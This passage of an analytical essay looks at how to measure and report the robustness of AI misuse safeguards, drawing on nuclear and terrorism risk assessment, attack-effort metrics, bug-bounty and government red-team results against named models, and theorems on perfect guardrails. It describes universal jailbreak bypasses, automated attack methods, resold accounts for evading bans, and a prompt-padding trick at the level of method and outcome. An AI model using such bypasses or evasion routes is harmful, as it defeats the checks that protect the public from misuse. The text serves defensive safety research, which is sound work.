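The online magazine Foom covered the paper in an article that also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A commenter there argued that it "doesn't matter" whether failures are correlated if an intelligent adversary can make unrelated failures happen at the same time. They thought AI safety should learn only from fields that also face intelligent opponents. They accepted that the analysis might help with current systems and worried mainly about applying it to more powerful ones. The article's author called the criticism valid.

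The objection is right that a correlation measured in ordinary conversations shows how the layers respond to ordinary users but puts no upper limit on what a determined attacker can do. Even if three layers have never failed together in a million such conversations, an attacker could still make them fail together by preparing a separate way past each one.

Correlation still matters, however. If all the layers share a weakness, the attacker can beat them with a single discovery, even when the developer has made it impossible to attack them one by one. In the example above, the shared weakness reduces the work from a billion attempts to about 10,000. The developer therefore needs to find and remove shared weaknesses, although this is not enough.

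*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) defends layering on similar grounds. It argues that a defence that is 10 per cent better on a fixed test is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. With several detectors that work by different mechanisms, the attacker must evade all of them at once, which the paper calls strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one detector. Three independent detectors might make the attack only three times harder than one if the attacker can defeat each separately, or a million times harder if not.

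### Whether to calculate the risk at all

Probabilities of failure on demand are used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the ways an accident could start and develop, estimate how likely each step is, and add up the results. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear analysts model thousands of scenarios this way, taking the probabilities from historical data, component tests and expert judgment. The method gained influence after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which several equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older methods had struggled to predict.

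Gutfraind and Bier write the total risk per year as a sum:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Each f is the number of times per year that analysts expect an event, and each c is the harm that event would do. An event that happens once in a hundred years and kills 200 people adds two expected deaths per year.

They argue that this sum is impractical to calculate for systems built on large language models, particularly against adaptive adversaries. It requires a complete list of possible events, which nobody can write for a technology that accepts any text and has so many uses. It also requires the frequency of each event, and there is little data on those frequencies.

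Instead of PRA, Gutfraind and Bier recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that do not need probabilities. Some are used in nuclear plants, such as safety margins, several layers of defence, and designs that enter a safe state when something unexpected happens. An AI system might, for instance, hand control to a human when it detects an anomaly. Others come from military science and game theory and are meant for intelligent opponents. They include secrecy, decoys, and randomising the defence so that an attacker cannot predict it.

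There is little evidence that the catalogue helps. In an earlier project, Gutfraind and a colleague used it to look for ways to reduce false statements by an AI system that answered questions from a knowledge base. They judged 15 per cent of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project. The project did not test security, and judging a strategy promising does not show that it works as a defence. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new kinds of failure, as happened at Three Mile Island.

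They reject probabilities for now, but expect risk management to move towards them as more data becomes available. More data will answer only part of their own objection. It will show how often a classifier fails on ordinary traffic, but records of past attacks describe people who faced an earlier defence, and later attackers will have read about the results.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes the other side and proposes adapting the method to AI instead of abandoning it. The disagreement has limited bearing on the nuclear comparison, because the nuclear industry also uses deterministic analysis, in which engineers select a limited set of accidents and show that the plant can withstand them, without estimating how likely they are. An AI developer could similarly select a limited set of attackers and show that its safeguards can withstand them.

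### The earlier debate about terrorism

Risk analysts had much the same argument about terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted PRA and used it in 2006 to rank 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts estimated the probability of each decision the terrorists would have to make, such as which agent to use.

The US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body unrelated to the nuclear regulator, reviewed this work in 2008 and recommended that the department stop using it until it had corrected the flaws. The reviewers found mathematical errors and objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. Terrorists observe the defences and look for weak points, so the probability of a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should work out what the attacker wants and knows,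 then derive what he is likely to do. The council said probability theory itself was suited to the task. It also suggested exercises in which a "red team" tries to win on the terrorists' behalf.

Critics also objected to the department's formula, which calculates risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the consequences. Cox argued in 2008 that the formula leaves out correlations between these three factors. Suppose a stadium is full half the time and empty otherwise, and terrorists would attack only when it is full. Multiplying the average chance of an attack by the average number of people present gives half of the true expected loss. An error this large can easily put the wrong target at the top of a list.

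In 2010 Ezell and four colleagues defended the department's approach. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure, since every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with several small invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

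In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is no longer accurate.

Another example does not depend on the attacker seeing the analysis. He can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on B, which would save 900,000 of them if B succeeded, or divide the budget, which would save 800,000 whichever plan succeeded. An analyst using conventional methods would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend defending only against B.

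But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. He uses B if it would, which has a 60 per cent chance, and otherwise switches to A. Concentrating on B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew, but they led to the worse decision because the attacker acted on better information.

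Their example about past records bears most directly on AI safeguards. Attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, so the defender decides to strengthen the defence against A. The totals hide the fact that skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks and unskilled ones most of the B attacks:

| Attackers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
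|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |
| All together | 46% | 11% |

B is in fact the easier attack for both groups. A stronger defence against A would push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. An AI developer could misread its logs in the same way. If thousands of casual users have copied one method with little success, it will look harmless in the totals, even though a few experts might succeed with it nearly every time.

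Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions instead. The defender lists the things the attacker might know, works out the expected loss in each case, and picks the defence whose worst case is least bad.

In a letter with a colleague, Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already take the terrorists' knowledge into account when they estimate probabilities. He also complained that toy examples did not prove the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take the terrorists' knowledge into account when they don't have it themselves. They added that one counterexample, however small, is enough to refute a general claim.

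Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but Ezell's practical complaint still has some merit, because a robust decision requires someone to list what the attacker might know. Brown and Cox's examples also do not show that conventional analysis always fails. In one version of their two-plan case, the attacker learns too little from his research to change his choice, and the usual recommendation to defend only against B is correct.

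This suggests that the usefulness of PRA depends largely on how much an attacker can learn before committing to an attack. A terrorist may get only one attempt, and rehearsing it is risky. Someone attacking an AI safeguard can often try a request, see the answer and try again within seconds, at almost no cost. The case against conventional probabilities is therefore stronger for AI safeguards than for terrorism.

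Some probabilities remain sound. The refusal rate that Perez and Sharma reported for ordinary traffic describes users who mostly had no interest in the classifier, so it should hold as long as the traffic stays similar. Engineers can also use ordinary methods to estimate the chance that a faulty software update switches off a safeguard. For deliberate attacks, a developer can estimate the probability that an attacker with a given level of skill will succeed within a given number of attempts or hours, but the estimate has to come from testers who adapt as they go. It doesn't measure how many such attackers exist.

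## Attack effort as the measure of a safeguard, and how it falls

Attack effort is the time, skill, money and number of attempts an attacker needs to find or use a way past a safeguard. Developers measure it when they estimate how long an attacker would need. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring computer security in this way. Littlewood and colleagues were dissatisfied with the official security ratings of their day, which reflected the protections built into a system. A higher rating made it more likely that the system would resist attack, but did not indicate how much attack it would withstand. Reliability engineers could already estimate how long a device would probably run before it failed, and Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar figure for security.

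### Effort in place of time

Time is a poor measure of security because a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Engineers avoid a similar problem with reactor protection systems by counting failures per demand instead of per year.

For deliberate attacks, Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring effort instead of time. Effort includes the attacker's money, hours, experience and ability, as well as work done away from the target, such as practising on a similar system. It also covers attacks that take no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

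If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the security of the system can be written as a function:

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system is still secure after an attacker has spent effort e. In the simplest case, every hour of work has the same chance of success, so R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average effort per breach. If m is 100 hours, an attacker who works for 10 hours has about a 10 per cent chance of success, and one who works for 100 hours has a 63 per cent chance.

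Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are so regular. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as they run out of good ones. They also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. The researchers also questioned the simple formula's assumption that ten people working for 10 hours each are equivalent to one person working for 100.

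It also matters whose effort is measured. An expert can do more in an hour than a beginner, and the proposal gives no way to convert skill, time and money into a common unit. The attacker and the system's owner will also estimate the effort differently, because the attacker doesn't know which of her planned attacks will work, and the owner, who may know the system's weaknesses, doesn't know what she plans to try.

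Reward is also hard to measure. An attacker's gain from a breach usually differs from the owner's loss, and even failed attempts can be valuable. An attacker who has ruled out 900 of 1,000 possible passwords can sell that knowledge without having broken in. Members of the group later ran experiments on these problems. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two of them, designed to study how to measure effort and reward.

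With an AI system, the attacker's reward depends partly on how well the model still works after a bypass. Perez and Sharma gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2 per cent correctly. Under two kinds of attack, its score fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent, so those attackers would have got a much less capable assistant. Developers probably can't rely on this loss of capability. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI discussed one study that found losses of up to 92 per cent and more recent Anthropic work that found almost none in newer models.

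### From hours of testing to an estimate of risk

A developer cannot judge from a figure such as "40 hours" alone whether a safeguard is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, worked with outside researchers on a method for deciding this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the method using an invented developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, much like the national security case that Ortega proposes.

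The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. It then pays a red team to attack its system by trying to get useful answers to these requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

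Account bans would disrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. If opening a new account takes two days, three bans add six days.

The developer combines the curves and feeds them into a model of how far the safeguards slow down misuse. The model's central formula is:

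R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of serious attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards reduce p(t) by making each stage of the project take longer. An attacker who needs r requests and can make Q per day would take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time the red team's results suggest it would take to get those requests past the safeguards.

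Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and each attacker needs 300 requests to have a 20 per cent chance of success. At 10 requests a day, this takes 30 days without safeguards. If 40 per cent of attackers are willing to work that long, 8 succeed each year. If safeguards add 60 days, and only 5 per cent of attackers would continue for 90 days, 1 succeeds each year. From the harm caused by successful attacks, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without any AI system, then compares the rest with its limit.

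If someone publishes a bypass that works for all 300 requests, the extra 60 days shrink to almost nothing and the number of successes returns to 8, though not immediately, because attackers still need a month to do the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of this kind with example figures, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit. A developer that promised to fix such problems within one month, or else restrict access to the model, would therefore have been fast enough.

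The authors call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it works best for harms that take weeks or months to prepare. If an attacker could do the damage within a few days of getting the bypass, a month would be too long, and the authors leave that problem open. The method is probably most useful for forcing a developer to write down whom the safeguard is supposed to stop and for how long, the kind of standard a nuclear operator gets from the plant's design basis.

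### What testers have measured

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic. Perez and Sharma offered testers up to $35,000 for answers to their eight prohibited questions, all of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model marked the answers, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of one from an unprotected model. A bypass was "high-risk" if it worked for more than five of the eight questions. The programme tested four successive designs:

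| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that worked for all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final design, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

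The final design had the fewest high-risk bypasses per attempt, but the counts are small. If it had been no better than the first design, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk bypasses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before the last two tests.

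Three months later, OpenAI reported a much worse result. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), released with the model in April, says that AISI found a universal bypass of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, which took experts six hours to develop. The bypass worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including longer tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received was misconfigured. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber bypass that its other outside testers had found and verified, but that is weaker evidence than a new search would have been.

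Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. CNAS reports, citing the model's system card, that AISI developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Cyberattacks usually take many steps, so a bypass that works for only one answer is less useful for them.

FAR.AI compared four companies' models using about 1,500 combinations of mostly public attack methods. It called a bypass universal if the model gave detailed answers to at least 75 per cent of the questions in one area of harm. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had hundreds of universal bypasses, at a cost of less than $300 each. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. However, FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, so it regards the test as a minimum standard.

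The three accounts of Anthropic's models differ widely. AISI needed hours or days to bypass Fable 5, FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks never succeeded against it, and, according to the podcast's notes, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These results need not contradict each other, since the testers had different skills, methods and definitions of success, and Anthropic may have changed the safeguards between tests. But these differences make hours from different studies an unreliable way to rank models. Nor do Anthropic's January test and the GPT-5.5 result show that Anthropic's safeguards were hundreds of times stronger, because the January test covered weapons and relied on a public bounty, while the GPT-5.5 test covered cyberattacks and used government specialists.

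Some developers now measure effort in computing time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. This shows that OpenAI searched hard, but there is no accepted way to convert the figure into hours of expert work.

### How protection falls when the safeguard stays the same

Unlike a valve, which gets weaker because something happens to it, an AI safeguard can come to offer less protection without changing, because the effort needed to beat it also depends on what attackers know and which tools they have. Similarly, an unchanged cipher becomes easier to break as computers get faster.

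One possible cause is an automated method, published by AISI in February 2026, for finding bypasses in models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. CNAS calls it the strongest method of its kind and says it started a new era in which bypasses are easier to find. The quick results on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 fit this explanation but don't prove it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say which method the testers used, and nobody seems to have published a test of one unchanged safeguard before and after the method appeared.

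A footnote by Perez and Sharma describes the closest thing to such a test. In the bounty programme, 569,000 attempts produced no universal bypass of their third design, but experts outside the programme found universal bypasses of the same design with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote does not give the hours they spent, but the case shows how much the result can depend on who is searching and what tools they use.

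A more capable attacking model could have the same effect. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an AI model to attack others automatically with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five other models judged the answer harmful. Across the two kinds of attack used on every target, 2.72 per cent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against its successor, Fable 5.1. The increase could mean that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards or that the attacker was more capable. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds of testing because the old one was no longer the strongest available, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. These figures measure success rates rather than effort, although most of the successful adaptive attacks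 needed only one or two rounds of revision and no human expert.

Attack effort can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Account bans slow an attacker down only if new accounts are hard to get, and The Cognitive Revolution describes marketplaces where resellers make bans cheap to evade. If such a marketplace opened, a developer's estimate of how much time each ban adds to an attack would become too high, even though its banning system worked as before.

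Attack effort falls most simply when someone shares a bypass. AISI spent six hours finding a bypass for GPT-5.5, but a person who receives a finished one may need only minutes to use it. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic's proposed severity scale separates how easy a bypass is to discover from how much skill or effort it takes to use.

Inspecting the safeguard would not reveal any of this. An engineer could confirm that the classifier, its settings and the model are identical to the versions that passed the original test, and still not know that the effort needed to beat them had fallen from weeks to hours. Testers can only find out whether attackers have improved by attacking the safeguard again. Inspection can still find other faults. Perez and Sharma found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as bypasses, and the wrongly configured copy of GPT-5.5 shows that configuration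 mistakes happen even during official tests.

### Why repeating the same test is not enough

Nuclear plants also rely on regular tests of their standby equipment, which the industry calls surveillance testing. These tests are useful because they stay the same. If a diesel generator started in ten seconds last month and needs twenty today, the generator has probably changed. But an AI safeguard retested against last year's attacks would most likely pass, even if a new method had since made it ten times easier to beat. Testers therefore have to keep updating their methods and the models they use to attack.

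Updating the test makes its results harder to interpret. If the effort needed to break a safeguard falls from 100 hours to 10, either the safeguard has become weaker or the testers have become better. The public is less well protected in both cases, but the developer needs to know the cause to choose the right repair. It could find out by running the old test alongside the new one. If the safeguard still passes the old test, the cause is probably that attackers have improved.

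The right interval between tests is also harder to choose for a safeguard than for a valve. It depends on how often someone invents a better attack, which nobody can estimate from the safeguard's own history, whereas the interval for a valve depends on how quickly that type of valve tends to develop faults. A new attack method can weaken many companies' safeguards on the same day, but generators at different plants seldom fail together.

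The simulation by Clymer and colleagues gives a rough idea of the timing. If the risk takes three months to exceed the limit and the developer needs one month for repairs, the developer has at most two months to notice the problem, so a test every three months could be too late. They recommend that red teams keep working while the model is available, and that they be allowed to search the internet for new bypasses and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker might. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that more people will try to evade the safeguards after release, which is another reason not to rely on a single test beforehand. OpenAI has said it will run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously while the model is in use, and that it reproduces, mitigates and retests the bypasses people report.

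### What the hours leave out

Testers stop when their time or money runs out, so a search that finds nothing shows only that the required effort was greater than the effort spent. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that its testers spent 1,736 hours on the final design. If every hour had the same chance of success and a universal bypass took 580 hours on average, the testers would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in that time. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the average was above 580 hours for those testers and methods. It doesn't show that the average was 1,736 hours or that no universal bypass exists.

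Even this modest conclusion assumes that all hours are equal, which Littlewood and colleagues questioned. If 100 people had spent about 17 hours each, nobody would have tested what one person can do in 200. Such a test would also miss an attacker who needs a month to understand the system before making any progress.

The time a successful search takes can also be misleading. The tester who found the one high-risk bypass of Anthropic's final design estimated that it took 30 hours, but the whole group spent 1,736 hours and found no other high-risk bypass. The 30 hours are relevant if the attacker is as good as the best tester, and the 1,736 if the attacker is average, so a report should give both.

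Testers may also have different motives from attackers. A bounty of $35,000 will attract many capable people, but someone who could sell a bypass to criminals for more has a reason not to take part. The podcast's notes compare bypasses to "zero-days", software flaws that can be valuable because the developer does not know about them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy bypasses on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. The price would also give developers a measure of attack effort in money.

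In September 2026 Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1. Franco's automated attacks had drawn 1,282 harmful answers from the same model. Both can be true, because Franco counted individual answers on subjects including fraud, misinformation and cybercrime, while Anthropic referred only to the most serious bypasses. Readers need to know who searched, for how long and with which methods to judge a statement like Anthropic's.

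Effort figures will probably be least precise for the strongest safeguards, because a safeguard that resists testers for months may yield only one successful attack or none. Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to begin with systems of modest security, because only those would be breached often enough to study.

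## Whether a discovered bypass is a latent degraded condition

When a tester finds a bypass, the developer can say either that the safeguard had a hidden fault or that it works as well as it ever did and the tester was unusually skilled. A reporting duty modelled on the nuclear one would require a report under the first description but perhaps not under the second.

There is a good case for calling the bypass a hidden fault, because it would have worked the day before the tester found it. It would probably also have worked on the day the developer released the model, if neither the model nor its classifiers had changed since then. Nuclear operators must report this sort of weakness even if it has not yet stopped anything from working. An example is missing earthquake supports on the control panel of a generator that starts in every test.

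Software security dates weaknesses in much the same way. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) dates a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) from the release of the software containing it, and treats discovery as a later event. An AI model has no single line of faulty code, but a bypass seems to belong to a particular trained model, as a crack belongs to a particular pipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models trained in the same way have different weaknesses.

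If the weakness has existed since release, someone else may already have used it, so the developer should search old conversations for signs of this. The nuclear duty covers the previous three years, but Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study bypasses, so its search could probably go back about a month.

### Degraded compared with what

A safeguard is degraded only if it protects less well than it is supposed to, and no one expects today's safeguards to stop every attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust and predicts many minor bypasses and some narrow harmful ones. If the existence of a bypass made a safeguard degraded, every safeguard would be degraded from the day of its release, and the category would not help a regulator tell the best safeguards from the worst.

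Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that this problem is permanent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where he works, announced his result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

Vassilev begins with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. He treats the safeguards as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The developer's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a question about the weather in front of it and telling the system to ignore that part. The proof then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result from 1931 about the limits of what a finite set of rules can prove:

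1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the statement must be true of some of them.
3. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for one of the prompts, and then outputs that prompt. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a million), and the rest of the program is the same for every n. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n.
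4. If this program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n would have output something that no program that short can output. It therefore never finishes, which means that the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not seem to establish this. The checker in the proof fails to verify a statement about the length of programs, and a safeguard can refuse a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. A system that refused every prompt would be useless, but no adversarial prompt would evade it.

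*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) avoids this difficulty by requiring a safeguard to block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. It proves that if the model can produce any string of text, such a safeguard exists only if the policy is "decidable", meaning a computer can always work out whether an output violates it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run is not, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually reach a harmful step. Under that second policy, a safeguard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for safeguards that inspect programs before an AI agent runs them, and shows that no finite blacklist can cover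 all the dangerous programs.

Real systems accept and produce only a limited amount of text. Vassilev extends his proof to prompts of limited length, but Amer and colleagues point out that a computer can always decide whether something belongs to a finite set. A perfect safeguard therefore exists in principle for any model with a limit on the length of its outputs, but people may not be able to find it. Vassilev notes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt that would fit into a modern system.

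More importantly for reporting, none of these results quantifies the effort an attack takes. Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to build a bypass, and he expects new rules against known attacks to make their work harder. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't imply a minimum average error or determine how likely a successful attack is or what resources it would take. A safeguard is still imperfect in the sense of these theorems even if experts would need a thousand years to beat it.

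The objection therefore works only against a definition of "degraded" that counts any bypass, and nuclear engineers don't use such a definition either. A plant's licence allows its containment to leak a certain amount. The closest equivalent for an AI safeguard is a protection claim, in which the developer states what the safeguard will withstand and from whom. Similarly, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule that a system must never output X with a tolerated error rate, under a stated use and against a stated adversary.

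Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the government restricted the model, makes a rough claim of this kind. It describes the aim of making bypasses either narrow or, if universal, "very expensive" to produce, and of using monitoring to stop successful attacks quickly. This could serve as a baseline, since an easily produced universal bypass would contradict it and a narrow one would not. But no one could apply it without first putting a number on "very expensive".

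Some safeguards can fairly be judged against perfect enforcement. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as deleting files, if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one. If a forbidden action gets past a monitor designed to work this way, either the monitor is faulty or it did not observe every action, so the developer cannot attribute the failure to the theorem.

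### A danger that grows as knowledge spreads

A crack in a pipe is equally dangerous however many people know about it, but the danger of a bypass depends on who knows. A bypass known only to an honest tester does no harm, while one posted on a public forum can do a great deal. A bypass therefore seems to be more a fact about the people around the safeguard than about the safeguard itself.

Rescorla describes how the danger of a software vulnerability changes over time. It causes no break-ins before anyone discovers it. If the discoverer is malicious, a small group may exploit it in secret. Once somebody publishes it, break-ins increase as the method spreads, then decrease as people repair their machines or attackers lose interest. Earlier research that Rescorla cites found relatively few break-ins while attackers had only a description of the vulnerability, and many more once tools for exploiting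 it were available. Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find such a flaw in one company's system, somebody usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness.

All this concerns the risk the weakness creates, which can change while the weakness stays the same. Missing earthquake supports are more dangerous in California than in a region without earthquakes, but the panel lacks them in both places. Similarly, a bypass becomes more urgent to fix when people share it, though it already existed.

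Nobody can verify that a bypass is secret, because even a tester who has told no one cannot be sure that no one else has found the same method. It is therefore safer to treat the weakness as real from the start and to let the urgency of the response depend on who probably knows about it. A report about a bypass would have to cover who probably knows, which a report about a crack can leave out.

### What attackers can already do without the bypass

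The harm from a bypass also depends on what else is available to attackers. Amazon researchers used the bypass that led to the June restrictions to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders with the report could repeat the test.

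A containment leak does not become acceptable just because another plant leaks too, but an AI developer can define its protection claim relative to other tools. For example, it can promise only to withhold help that attackers could not easily get elsewhere. A bypass that gives attackers only help they could easily get elsewhere would then be consistent with the claim.

Anthropic also built a "safety margin" into its classifiers. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Similarly, engineers make pipe walls thicker than necessary, so corrosion can use up some of the extra thickness without making the pipe unsafe. According to Anthropic, the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June reached only the safety margin.

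A tester who demonstrates a bypass with a harmless request may have chosen that request out of caution, and the same method might work for worse ones. The developer needs to find out which other requests it works for before dismissing it. How much the bypass helps an attacker compared with other tools also changes over time. If the developer puts a more capable model behind the same classifier, an old bypass that gave little extra help may give a lot. That advantage shrinks when freely available models catch up. A bypass that was consistent with the claim in June may no longer be in December, and the developer can only notice this if it has kept a record of the bypass.

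### Fixing one bypass among many

Replacing a cracked valve stem removes a definite part of a plant's risk, but fixing one bypass may remove very little if thousands of others remain, because an attacker needs only one. If that is usually the case, a duty to report and repair each bypass would create a lot of work while adding little protection.

The seriousness of this objection depends on how many bypasses remain. Testers can try to estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method used to count the fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second sample. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

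Two teams of testers can do the same with bypasses. If they find n₁ and n₂ bypasses, and m of these are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15. The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| On both lists | Estimated total | Different bypasses found | Estimated number still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |

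With an overlap of 3, the developer could fix every bypass on both lists and still have about two thirds of the total left, whereas with an overlap of 12 it would have fixed almost all of them. The first estimate is also quite uncertain because it relies on so few shared finds. If the overlap had by chance been 2, the formula would have given 150, and if it had been 5, the formula would have given 60.

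The method assumes that every bypass is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. In practice both teams will probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Suppose a safeguard has 1,000 bypasses, of which 20 are easy and 980 are hard. Each team has a 70 per cent chance of finding each easy one and a 0.2 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 14 easy ones and 2 hard ones, and about 10 bypasses appear on both lists. The estimate is then 16 × 16 / 10, or about 26, which is close to the number of easy bypasses but far below the true total of 1,000.

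Other problems push the estimate up. Teams with different specialities may find mostly different bypasses even if few exist. The formula also assumes that both teams search the same set of bypasses, but a developer may retrain its model between the two searches. If retraining replaces some weaknesses with new ones, as the study of identically trained models suggests it might, the lists will overlap less.

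The teams must also agree on what counts as one bypass. Vassilev's trick with the weather turns a single prompt into infinitely many, so it makes sense to count methods instead of prompts. Counting methods also weakens the objection, since a repair can block a method and all its variants. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's position that such problems require long-term effort, and write that developers can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses with a few examples. They also cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models. A good defence against one technique might therefore remove many of these bypasses.

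However, repairs can make a product less useful. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June report blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A developer that responded to hundreds of methods in this way could end up with a product that few people want to use.

Fixing the known bypasses can still help when most of them remain unknown. In the example with 1,000 bypasses, fixing everything the two teams found would remove only about 22. A third team of the same ability would then find about 3 instead of 16, because most of the easy-to-find ones would be gone. Three may be enough for an attacker, so the safeguard would still be far from secure, but finding them would take considerably more work. The effort needed to find the next bypass is therefore a better measure of a safeguard's condition than the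 number of bypasses that remain.

### Whether vulnerabilities run out

Software researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities uses up the supply. If it does, people should find fewer of them in a given program as time passes. Rescorla tested this with a model from reliability engineering:

rate = Nbe^(−bt)

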